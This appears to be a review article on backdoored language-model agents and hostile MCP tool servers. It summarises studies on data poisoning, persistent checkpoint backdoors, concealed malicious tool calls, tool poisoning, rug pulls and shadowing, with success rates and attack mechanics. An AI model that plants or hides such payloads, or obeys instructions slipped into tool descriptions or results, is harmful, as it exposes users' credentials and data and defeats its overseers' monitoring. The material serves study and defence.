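| Planted rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

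The largest agent produced the payload about half the time when a request contained the file path, and about once in 55 attempts when the rare string appeared. Clean post-training did not fully remove the poison in either case, but the two triggers pose very different threats.

The 32 attempts at one request are also far from independent. In the run where the rare string worked best, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.9604³², or about 73%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The backdoor must therefore have appeared in none of the attempts at most requests, and in roughly one in five attempts at the rest.

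Clean SFT strengthened the attack. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models had an average Pass@32 of 30.2% with the file path (individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%) and 0.4% with the rare string. After SFT, the averages were 92.0% and 13.1%. Hu and colleagues explain that the association was already in the weights after pretraining, but the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, which SFT teaches. A developer who tested the base model and found little could therefore bring out the backdoor by fine-tuning on their own clean data. DPO then changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered the rate slightly in some cases.

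It is harder to say how far this carries over to commercial agents. Post-training took under 6% of the processor time for the largest model, compared with roughly a sixth of the training time for Olmo 3, and the reinforcement learning consisted of 200 single-step tasks. Many developers also add a stage of selected, high-quality text between pretraining and SFT, which Hu and colleagues did not test. But commercial models may be more vulnerable because they are far larger than 4 billion weights, and the attack's success rate rose with model size in every configuration that worked at all.

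### An ordinary path against a rare string

Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably comes from the requests and not the triggers, because the researchers tested each trigger with a different kind of request. For the rare string, they used everyday shell tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and added a short note or log excerpt that contained the string. They deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. For the file path, they used requests to set up machines, and their published example mentions a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a fairly natural answer to a setup request but a strange answer to one of the everyday tasks.

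Unpoisoned models never produced the payload on any request, so the attacker's address came from the poison. But it is unclear how much the backdoor's selectivity depends on the company name, because the clean-prompt controls reported for the poisoned models are plain shell tasks and include no setup requests that mention another company's files.

Hu and colleagues found that the models had not merely memorised particular paths. After SFT, Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths that the poison never contained and 92.2% on paths that it did. An attacker would need to know only the name that tends to appear in the victim's directory structure, not the structure itself.

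### Why stating the rule beat demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. An attacker would not know the developer's conversation format, so the researchers formatted these conversations in 32 public formats and left out the one their agents would use. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as a forum answer, a maintenance guide or a note on a code change, that stated the rule linking the trigger to the payload as if it were a fact about how systems behave.

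Demonstrations did much worse than declarations, even though they resemble what the agent will later do. In the 4-billion-weight model, declarations reached 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string, as shown in the table, while demonstrations reached 3.2% and 0.0%.

The researchers attribute this to the two designs teaching the model different things. A demonstration teaches it a habit of replying in a certain way to a certain kind of message. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it trains new habits over that one. What the model learns from a declaration is closer to a piece of knowledge, which it can draw on in any format. Clean examples of good terminal work neither contradict nor correct that knowledge.

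*Believe It or Not* (2025), which fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to plant false facts, fits this account. It found that stating a false fact directly and consistently across the documents made it stick. The documents' realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of their sources had little effect. An attacker could therefore write plain, repetitive prose instead of convincing fakes of agent sessions.

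The explanation is still a hypothesis. The declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also used mock conversations in formats that did not match the final model's, but their gibberish attack survived almost perfectly. Demonstrations may be enough to teach a crude behaviour but not an exact command. Whatever the explanation, a training-data filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the stronger poison.

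### How many documents it took

A poisoning rate of 0.1% is a lot of text. Hu and colleagues equate a rate of 0.0005% with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% means roughly 500,000 documents, averaging about 200 tokens each. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish.

With fewer documents the attack weakened sharply. Using the rare string and the 4-billion-weight model, with one run at each amount, Pass@32 after all the training was:

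- 20.0% with about 500,000 documents.
- 0.8% with 50,000 documents.
- 1.4% with 2,500 documents.

The last two figures are in the wrong order, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the noise of single runs. At 2,500 documents, the payload appeared in 0.07% of single attempts. The same tasks without the trigger never produced it, but an attacker would still gain little for the effort. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, including one with the largest model and the file path.

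The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore does not extend to this payload. The contrast is slightly smaller when measured in tokens, because the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments were much longer and held about 420,000 tokens, while the 2,500 documents here held about 500,000. With similar amounts of poisoned text, poisoning reliably produced gibberish straight after pretraining in one study, and in the other it produced a specific command on 1.4% of requests after the full training process, with 32 tries at each request. An exact command seems harder to plant or keep than gibberish.

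Nobody has yet found the minimum number of poisoned documents for the most dangerous combination, the file path and the 4-billion-weight model. Hu and colleagues tested it with about 500,000 documents and with 250, but nothing in between. We also don't know whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters for this kind of payload. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the larger model trained on 100 billion. Dilution would explain the difference, but so might chance, because results vary so much between seeds.

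Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker using web comments has about a 0.13% chance per page of getting a document into a corpus. At those odds, the attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to get 500,000 documents in, which looks out of reach for comment spam, and about 1.9 million pages for 2,500. An attacker who controls whole websites would face different odds, which neither study measured.

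### A poisoned checkpoint meets clean data

An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint has fewer obstacles, because they don't need to get examples into a training corpus and the backdoor only has to survive the developer's own training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this case with coding agents. They trained a backdoor into three published Qwen coding models using 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example had a particular comment in its code and ended with a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The other had the same context without the comment and ended with the agent's normal next step.

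The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. They fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean sessions in which an agent had fixed a software problem, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks. The reward was full for solving a task, partial for a patch that resembled the correct one, and zero for no patch. The attacker's and developer's data had no tasks in common. To measure the attack's success, the researchers had the model continue 100 unfinished sessions containing the trigger, once each, and counted how often it issued the full command.

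| Model size | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the drop in attack success here came from SFT, and almost none came from reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues had already found that a poisoned customer-service agent's attack success rate stayed at about 99.7% through reinforcement learning. They explain that the reward depends on whether the agent completes clean tasks, and the trigger never appears in those tasks, so nothing penalises the payload.

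In a second test, Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, and the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six sessions out of 100, and the researchers say they do not know whether such increases would recur.

Clean SFT erased most of this backdoor, though it had brought out the one that Hu and colleagues planted. The two experiments started differently. Zhan and colleagues began with models that already worked as agents and produced the payload every time, so the rate could only fall. They had planted the backdoor with demonstrations in a short fine-tuning run, while Hu and colleagues had mixed statements of a rule into the training data from the start. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models also differ, but it agrees with the finding that declarations outlast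 demonstrations.

More clean training helped, but how much depended on what it contained. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered the 7-billion-weight model's rate only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, training on 4,871 sessions that the model had never seen lowered the rate to 2%. New material seems more useful than repetition, though these sessions were also failed attempts at their tasks, which may also have affected the result. In pretraining, Souly and colleagues likewise found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first.

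The 30-billion-weight result deserves some caution because the attack badly damaged the model. It solved 101 of 300 tasks on a standard test of software repair before the attack and 20 afterwards, and clean training did not restore its ability. A developer would be unlikely to build a product on such a model, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful attacker could do with a model of that size. For the same reason, the study neither confirms nor contradicts the rise with model size that Hu and colleagues found.

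### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues identified two properties of the released model that make one backdoor outlast another. The first is strength, meaning the probability the model assigns to the payload once the trigger has appeared. Two backdoors can both succeed 100% of the time even when this probability is higher for one than for the other, and the one with the higher probability takes more training to wear down.

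The second property, gradient compatibility, concerns the direction in which clean training pushes the weights. Training measures the model's error as a number called the loss, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Let L be the loss on the backdoor (low when the payload is very probable after the trigger), g_b its gradient, g_c the gradient of the clean task and η the size of the step. After one clean update:

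L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

The product g_b · g_c is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. A step that improves the model's ordinary work then also lowers the loss on the backdoor, so the developer's clean data strengthens the attack. When the product is negative, the same step weakens the attack. The backdoors in the table above had negative compatibility, which fits their rapid decline.

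To test this, the researchers made many versions of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each on the same clean data. Among versions with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors still worked 23% of the time afterward, and the strongest up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, higher compatibility generally meant better survival, though not at every step. The formula holds only for a single small update, and the directions shift as training goes on, so it can indicate only a tendency.

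There may also be a structural reason for backdoors to share directions with useful skills. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's language. The trigger activated parts of the network that overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. If a backdoor uses parts of the network that the model needs anyway, clean training may preserve them for that reason. Nobody has shown the same overlap for a backdoor that makes tool calls.

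### Backdoors built to last

An attacker can try to strengthen a backdoor and make it more compatible with ordinary coding work before publishing a checkpoint. Zhan and colleagues did this by giving their backdoored models a further round of training, which also preserved normal behaviour. An attacker would not have the developer's clean sessions, so they used their own as a stand-in. Compatibility rose from negative to slightly positive in all three models, and far more of the backdoor survived.

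| Model size | Original backdoor, after all clean training | Hardened backdoor, after all clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 8% | 36% |

The 7-billion-weight agents built from the original and the hardened checkpoints each solved 27 of 300 repair tasks at the end of training, so this test detected no loss of performance from the hardening. On release, before any clean training, the hardened 7-billion-weight model produced the payload in 5% of contexts without a trigger. A developer who watched the commands of a newly downloaded model might catch that. Detection would be harder during reinforcement learning, when the false trigger rate was zero at every check.

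Choosing a better trigger can also help a backdoor survive further training. The method in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) searches for trigger text whose gradient lines up with that of clean training. Zhan and colleagues tried it on the 7-billion-weight model, in an earlier experiment where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. After clean SFT, the original backdoor succeeded 40% of the time, the one with the optimised trigger 52%, the hardened one 80%, and one combining both methods 100%. The original backdoor succeeded twice as often as in the experiment with separate tasks, so an attacker who can guess what a developer will train on may do better than the main results imply. Many developers train on the same few public datasets, which could make guessing easier.

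### What a 2% success rate means over time

When the trigger came at the first possible place in the session, the original backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model succeeded in only 2 of 100 sessions after all the clean training. It would be easy to call such a backdoor dead, but small chances add up over many exposures. If each exposure has a 2% chance of producing the payload, the chance of at least one success in 50 exposures is

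1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. After 149 exposures it passes 95%.

This calculation assumes that the chance is the same each time, that the exposures are independent, and that nobody notices the trigger and intervenes. Independence is the weakest assumption. Zhan and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable next token, so rerunning the same session would give the same result. If one user kept repeating a single task, 50 exposures could raise the chance little above that of one exposure. Similarly, Hu and colleagues got 20% from 32 attempts at the same request, where independence would have given 73%. The 64% figure fits better when the 50 exposures are 50 different tasks, perhaps spread over many users.

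The 2% is also a rough estimate. Two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%, so the chance of at least one success over 50 exposures could be between 11% and 97%. If the true rate is 2%, even a developer who knew the trigger and tried it in 50 different sessions would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

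## What can a poisoned model do once it has tools?

An agent's harness executes a tool call caused by a backdoor like any other, so a poisoned model can do harm without a person acting on what it wrote. Before executing a call, the harness checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit its schema and, depending on the settings, that the user allows this kind of action. A malicious call can pass all three checks. For example, a shell tool's schema typically defines the command as a string of text, so a command that deletes a folder fits it as well as one that lists the folder's contents. The call doesn't show whether the model produced it for the user's task or because of a trigger.

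### One request and one extra call

In Syros and colleagues' example of the attack, a user asks a coding agent to find leftover TODOs, the reminders programmers write in their code.

1. The agent searches the project's files.
2. The search result contains the trigger, which the attacker has managed to get into one of the files.
3. The model's next output contains two tool calls, one that continues the search and one that carries the payload.
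4. The harness finds both calls valid, executes them and adds the results to the context.
5. The model finishes the task and lists the TODOs. Its reply does not mention the other command.

A poisoned model can make a malicious tool call while handling an innocent request and leave the call out of its reply. The answer may still be correct, so the user has no reason to look further. *SilentCall* (2026) found that models learn this concealment without any reward for hiding, through supervised fine-tuning on examples whose replies never mention the malicious call. The backdoor then activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Because an agent's own account may omit such calls, a user or monitor has to check the record of its tool calls to find out what it did.

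### Three payloads in a coding agent

*Kerkoporta*, the November 2026 study by Syros and colleagues, tested such backdoors in two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, one with 4 billion weights and the other with 9 billion. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, and are small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2,400 solved coding tasks, with poisoned examples added. Each poisoned example was paired with a clean version that lacked the trigger and the payload, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and not to the surrounding context. A short run of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks followed, to restore the skills that fine-tuning had damaged.

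The researchers chose one payload against each of the three properties that computer security traditionally protects:

- **Availability:** the agent deletes the user's working files. This ends the task, so the user will notice.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent installs a hook that sends every command later run in the user's terminal to the attacker. The task continues normally.
- **Integrity:** the agent opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. The task continues here too.

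For the main test, they took five open-source projects that were not used in training and put the trigger into a file name or a file's contents. They then gave the agent, with Claude Code as its harness, an ordinary job, such as summarising the project, and ran it 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without. The table shows attack success rates after the first training stage. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean tasks.

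| Payload | 4 billion, 25% poison | 4 billion, 50% poison | 9 billion, 25% poison | 9 billion, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Reverse shell | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the smaller model's success rate with the command-leaking payload was 96.2%, the figure that the study's abstract highlights.

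These rates count only the runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. In the 94.8% case, the agent encountered it in 90 of 100 runs and executed the payload in 85. Each rate is also an average over only five projects, whose results varied widely. With the command-leaking payload and the higher poison rate, the larger model's success rate ranged from 37% in one project to 100% in two others.

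False triggers were rare. The payload never appeared in a clean run in 11 of the 12 combinations in the table. The exception was the larger model with the reverse-shell payload and the higher poison rate, which opened the connection in 5 of 20 clean runs on one project.

Microsoft warned of the same threat that month in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the warning does not independently confirm its results.

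### Many poisoned examples, and a visible train of thought

The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. At poisoning rates of 10% or less (at most about 240 poisoned examples), the command-leaking payload never succeeded in the five new projects, though it sometimes succeeded on tasks like those in the training data. At 25%, all three payloads worked in 86% to 100% of runs on familiar tasks but in only 33% to 63% of runs on the new projects. Attackers or researchers who test a backdoor only on familiar tasks could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

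It is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters here, because Syros and colleagues kept the clean data fixed and both rose together, from about 600 poisoned examples at the 25% rate to 1,200 at 50%. *SilentCall* varied the poisoned and clean data separately over 161 training runs. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it never did with fewer than 750. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also began to make the malicious call on ordinary requests. The threshold depends on the task and the model, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned examples for their customer-service agent.

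The poisoned examples in *Kerkoporta* also included reasoning sentences that identified the trigger and stated that the model would issue the payload. When the researchers removed those sentences, the attack's success rate in the new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. The researchers also present this result as a comparison with BadAgent, a 2024 method that trains agents on triggers and malicious actions without such reasoning.

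This dependence is a weakness, because anyone who reads the model's reasoning can spot the attack before it happens. But Syros and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoned models produced the attacker's output while their visible reasoning looked harmless. They suggest that similar training could hide their own backdoor, though they did not test this.

### What the victim sees on ordinary tasks

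An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint needs people to adopt it, so it has to perform well. Before and after the attack, the researchers tested each model on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model and benchmark | Original | After poisoned SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
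| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost ability. That holds for the smaller model, which beat the original on one benchmark. For the larger model, it holds only if tasks that ran out of time are excluded, though a user would experience those as failures. With those tasks excluded, its final scores are 57.8% and 57.9%, against 51.3% and 59.2% for the original. The poisoned models tended to work longer and hit the time limit more often, probably because they had learned to imitate the lengthy reasoning of a bigger model.

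Still, a drop from 54% to 47% would not look suspicious in a free model that someone had fine-tuned at home. The attack success rate barely changed during the repair stage, which fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning on clean tasks leaves backdoors mostly intact.

### A standard interface makes the backdoor portable

Agent backdoors are older than MCP. In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) classified them by what the attack achieves and where the trigger appears. Agents then wrote their actions as ordinary text, and each framework used its own code to turn that text into actions. A backdoor trained for one framework's conventions could easily produce text that another framework would ignore.

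Harnesses now describe their tools to models through explicit schemas, and models produce structured tool calls. Developers adopted this arrangement, which includes MCP, so that any model could work with any harness. This compatibility also helps attackers, because a poisoned model can work in harnesses other than the one it was poisoned for. Syros and colleagues took models poisoned on Claude Code sessions and ran them, unchanged, in two other harnesses. In this comparison, the smaller model executed the command-leaking payload in 97.0% of runs under Claude Code, 74.0% under Pi, an open-source harness, and 37.3% under OpenAI's Codex CLI. The larger model executed it in 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0% of runs, respectively.

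Pi's shell tool closely resembles the one in Claude Code. The tool in Codex has a different name and expects the command in a different form, which probably explains the lower rates. The larger model still usually adapted the payload to a tool it had not seen during poisoning. Agents need this ability to use any unfamiliar tool, and it also helps the backdoor work with new tools.

MCP standardises how servers describe their tools, but tool names and arguments vary between servers. A payload should therefore work on more agents if it uses tools that most agents have in some form, such as a shell or a way to fetch web pages, than if it is written for one company's invoicing tool.

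An attacker can instead restrict the backdoor to one harness. In a further experiment, the payload was meant to appear only if the context contained the trigger and the tool list included a particular Claude Code tool. With that tool present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger. Without the tool, or under Pi, it never succeeded with either model, even though the trigger was still in the context. A security team that tested the model in a different harness would therefore have missed the backdoor even if it knew the trigger.

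### Leaking what the agent remembers

The agents in *Kerkoporta* had a shell, which gives an agent about as much power as it can have on a computer. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows what a backdoor can do with two tools that sound much safer, one that looks up stored facts about the user and one that fetches web pages.

The attacker publishes a model that specialises in one field and runs a server that looks like a documentation search service. The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from that field, anywhere in the user's question, so the intended victims supply it themselves. When triggered, the model looks up what the agent has stored about the user, such as a name, email address and location. It then makes two calls at once, a real web search for the user's question and a request to the attacker's server with the personal details encoded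 in the web address, and gives the user a helpful answer.

Zhang and Pei trained three open models with 7 to 20 billion weights on the vocabulary of livestreaming, dementia care and machine-learning courses. Each test had 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general questions without it.

- The models made both the memory call and the request to the attacker in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions.
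- False triggers occurred in about 1% of general questions with a one-word trigger, and in at most 0.3% with longer ones.
- Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by 0.9%.

The general questions came from a broad collection of instructions. Questions from the same field without the trigger words would have been a harder test, because the model seems more likely to show the poisoned behaviour by mistake on those. The attack also used far more poisoned data than *Kerkoporta*, with 125,000 triggered examples for each field.

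The attacker's server can then reply, and its reply enters the agent's context as if it were a search result. Zhang and Pei used these replies to steer the conversation towards details that the attacker still lacked. Many systems that give search results to a model first use a reranker, which passes on only the most relevant results, and some add a filter against prompt injection. With a reranker and the filter LLM Guard, an explicit request for the user's location reached the model 27.1% of the time. A factual remark that connection quality varies by region got through 81.2% of the time, because it contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

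After the remark reaches the model, the model must still ask the question and the user must answer. Zhang and Pei did not measure this in real conversations, but they estimate that five turns would leak about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user always cooperates, and about 2.6 if there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists. These totals are rough. Their formula is 2(p + p² + … + p⁵), where p is the chance that a turn succeeds, and it gives only 5 to 6 details at the rates they measured behind the two filters they tested. All the experiments used invented people in a sandbox.

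### How a page or server can deliver the trigger

In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger always arrived in a tool's output, as a file name in a listing or as text in a file. A web page or support ticket that the agent reads could also deliver it. Zhang and Pei's server can keep the backdoor active by putting trigger words into its replies, so that later turns activate it even if the user has changed the wording. Their estimates assume that this works every time.

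In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how planted text spreads inside an agent. They divided an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use, and built a test system that can corrupt one stage while leaving the others alone. They used it to run seven published attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, shop on websites and make driving decisions. The table shows average attack success rates for each model family.

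| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Corrupted memory was the most effective route in four of the five families. Feng and colleagues attribute this to agents repeatedly loading stored text back into their context. In their summary, they describe the GPT figures as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted. However, these figures match the average success rates, and an attack can succeed without the trigger lasting over many steps.

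The study is better evidence about how attacks reach an agent than about poisoned models. Most of the seven attacks don't change the language model's weights. The original version of BadAgent does, but Feng and colleagues ran every attack by modifying one stage of the agent in their own software. BadAgent succeeded in only 7% to 27% of triggered tasks, and they tested it only on open models. The finding that text stored in memory re-enters the model's input does apply to poisoned models. If a trigger gets into an agent's stored notes, it could activate the backdoor in later sessions without further action by the attacker.

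An MCP server can put a trigger either in a result it returns or in a tool's description. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that the host typically loads tool descriptions into the system prompt, so a trigger there would be in the context before the user has typed anything. The server does not need a dangerous tool of its own. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results from one server influence the agent's calls to others, and that nothing tracks where the data came from. A weather server could therefore supply the trigger for a payload that uses the shell.

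The harness-specific backdoor in *Kerkoporta* depended on a certain tool being in the model's tool list. Every MCP server that a user connects adds tools to that list, so an attacker could train a backdoor that activates when the list contains the name of a tool that only the attacker's server offers. This method would be less visible, but it is an inference from the experiment, which used a tool built into Claude Code.

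There seems to be no published experiment in which a live MCP server delivers the trigger to a poisoned model. Syros and colleagues delivered triggers through the harness's own file tools. Zhang and Pei mention MCP as a typical way to give an agent both memory and web access, but they used simulated tools. Feng and colleagues injected their attacks within their own test system. Moving from built-in tools to MCP looks like a small step, because the output of both ends up in the same context. It is harder to guess how often the attack would succeed, because even with built-in tools and the same trigger, the smaller *Kerkoporta* model at the lower poison rate leaked commands in 95% of runs on one project and in none on another.

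### Fixed commands and payloads that adapt

All three payloads in *Kerkoporta* are fixed commands that the model memorized. The researchers scored how accurately it reproduced them, and nearly every copy was exact. The download command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining is also fixed, as is the payload of Lazarus, which Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes as an edit to fewer than ten neurons.

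A fixed command can still lead to a flexible attack if it gives someone else control. A reverse shell lets the attacker explore the machine and decide what to do, and the attacker can change a downloaded script from one day to the next. In Zhang and Pei's attack, the model fills a fixed pattern with whatever it finds in the user's stored data, and the server chooses what to request next. In these cases the attacker or the attacker's software makes the decisions, which requires a network connection that the victim might block.

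*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) trained models to ignore the user's original request and follow any instruction between two copies of a trigger word. Because the payload isn't part of the training, the attacker can write a new instruction for each victim and hide it in a page or a tool result. This gives the attacker the reach of a prompt injection and the reliability of a backdoor, but requires putting a readable instruction back into the text.

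None of these studies shows a poisoned model that, once triggered, inspects its surroundings, decides for itself what to steal and plans several steps to get it. This is only weak reassurance, because the models in *Kerkoporta* and in Zhang and Pei's study had between 4 and 20 billion weights. Much larger open models already do long, multi-step work for their users, and a backdoor in one of them could use the same abilities.

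## How can a hostile tool server mislead a model that was never poisoned?

An unpoisoned model can make the same harmful tool calls as a poisoned one if text it reads while working leads it to. The attacker only has to run a server the victim connects to, or write something the victim's agent will read.

### One context for orders and data

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use MCP, describe what the model sees at any step as

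c = (h, p, S, R)

where h is the standing instructions, p the user's request, S the descriptions and schemas of the available tools, and R the results that tools have returned so far. Someone who runs a tool server cannot change h or p, but writes part of S and part of R. An attack succeeds when the model treats a sentence from S or R as if it stood in h or p.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the model reads the server's text at three moments: tool descriptions when it plans, notes on individual parameters when it fills in a call, and the result when it decides what to do next. They also read the code of eleven popular frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. None contained a check meant to stop poisoned descriptions. They reported five problems to four vendors, who rejected all five reports.

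### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning became widely known through *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The demonstration used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and a tool that adds two numbers.

1. The user connects a server that offers the adding tool. The tool's description tells the model to read two files first and to pass their contents in a third parameter. One file often holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the other is the user's private login key. The description gives a false reason, namely that the tool will not work otherwise.
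2. The host puts the description into the model's context.
3. The user asks for a sum.
4. The model reads the two files, then calls the adding tool with the two numbers and the files' contents.
5. The server returns the correct sum and keeps the rest.

The description also included instructions for the model to hide all this behind an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded view of its dialog did not show the full input, so the user approved what looked like an addition.

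### A description that changes after approval

Some clients ask users to approve a server's tools when they install the server. The server can later change a tool's description, and a client that does not check for changes will pass the new description to the model. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull.

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published a detailed scenario of such an attack (Microsoft, 2026). In the scenario, a finance department builds an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can query the company's supplier records, use email and call an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The department approves the server without a separate security review.

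Later, an update to that server changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that people see. The new description includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the agent's next call, supposedly for a fraud check. If the company's settings do not require a fresh approval, the new description takes effect at once. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends them with the bank details to the server, which returns a believable answer and logs the invoices for the attacker.

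Microsoft stresses that the attack exploits no flaw in its Copilot software and that the agent has permission for every step it takes. Microsoft refers to techniques "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but names no victim and reports no success rate. Its post is therefore better evidence of how the attack would work in an ordinary company than of how often it happens.

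Malicious instructions may also be more effective when they come from a tool that people already rely on. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time through a familiar tool, such as a standard file reader, and 82.8% through a newly introduced one. The paper suggests that models, like people, examine familiar tools less closely.

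### One server's text and another server's tool

The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together, so a description from one server can change how it uses a tool from another. Invariant Labs call this shadowing. In their second experiment, they connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and a hostile one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a false technical rule that all email had to go to a certain address. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent never called the adding tool, so a log of its calls would show only the trusted email tool.

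In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of attack works. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added one poisoned tool to the list in the model's system prompt, and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a call to one of the server's legitimate tools that followed the instructions in the poisoned description. Language models drafted the test cases and the researchers checked them by hand. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, but its counts for the three attack types add up to 1,497.

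The average attack success rate was 36.5% over 20 settings, which covered 16 models, four of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Rates ran from 5.1% for one of the Qwen3 models to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. They also differed by type of attack:

- **Changed argument (46.7%):** the description makes the model alter one detail of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email.
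- **Hijacked request (36.7%):** the poisoned tool poses as a common function, such as telling the time. When the user asks for that function, the model makes a different and harmful call.
- **Hijacked background step (26.7%):** the poisoned tool poses as a routine check that must come before, say, any work with files.

Wang and colleagues think changing a tool call's arguments works best because the call still looks like what the user asked for. Models almost never refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text. In some of the other failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers did not count as a success because it is less stealthy. The average success rate therefore understates how often the description influenced the model.

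A planted command rarely worked on its own. The researchers took commands from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of instructions hidden in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, against 41.8% for the purpose-built descriptions, which also told the model when to act and gave it a plausible reason. A tool result is the newest text in the context, but a description is one entry in a long list, and the model has little reason to return to it unless it says when to act.

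### Instructions in results, and fields that ask for too much

A server can keep its tool descriptions clean and put a harmful instruction in a tool's result. Anyone who reviews the tool beforehand will find nothing wrong, because the instruction appears only after the first call.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, compared this method with others. They built 405 hostile tools by altering real ones and combined them with 65 user tasks, which gave 2,000 attack cases. Unlike the MCPTox researchers, they ran the tools and then checked the agent's workspace to see whether, for example, a protected file had changed. Ten models had an average attack success rate of 40.4% over twelve types of attack. Five of the types use a single method:

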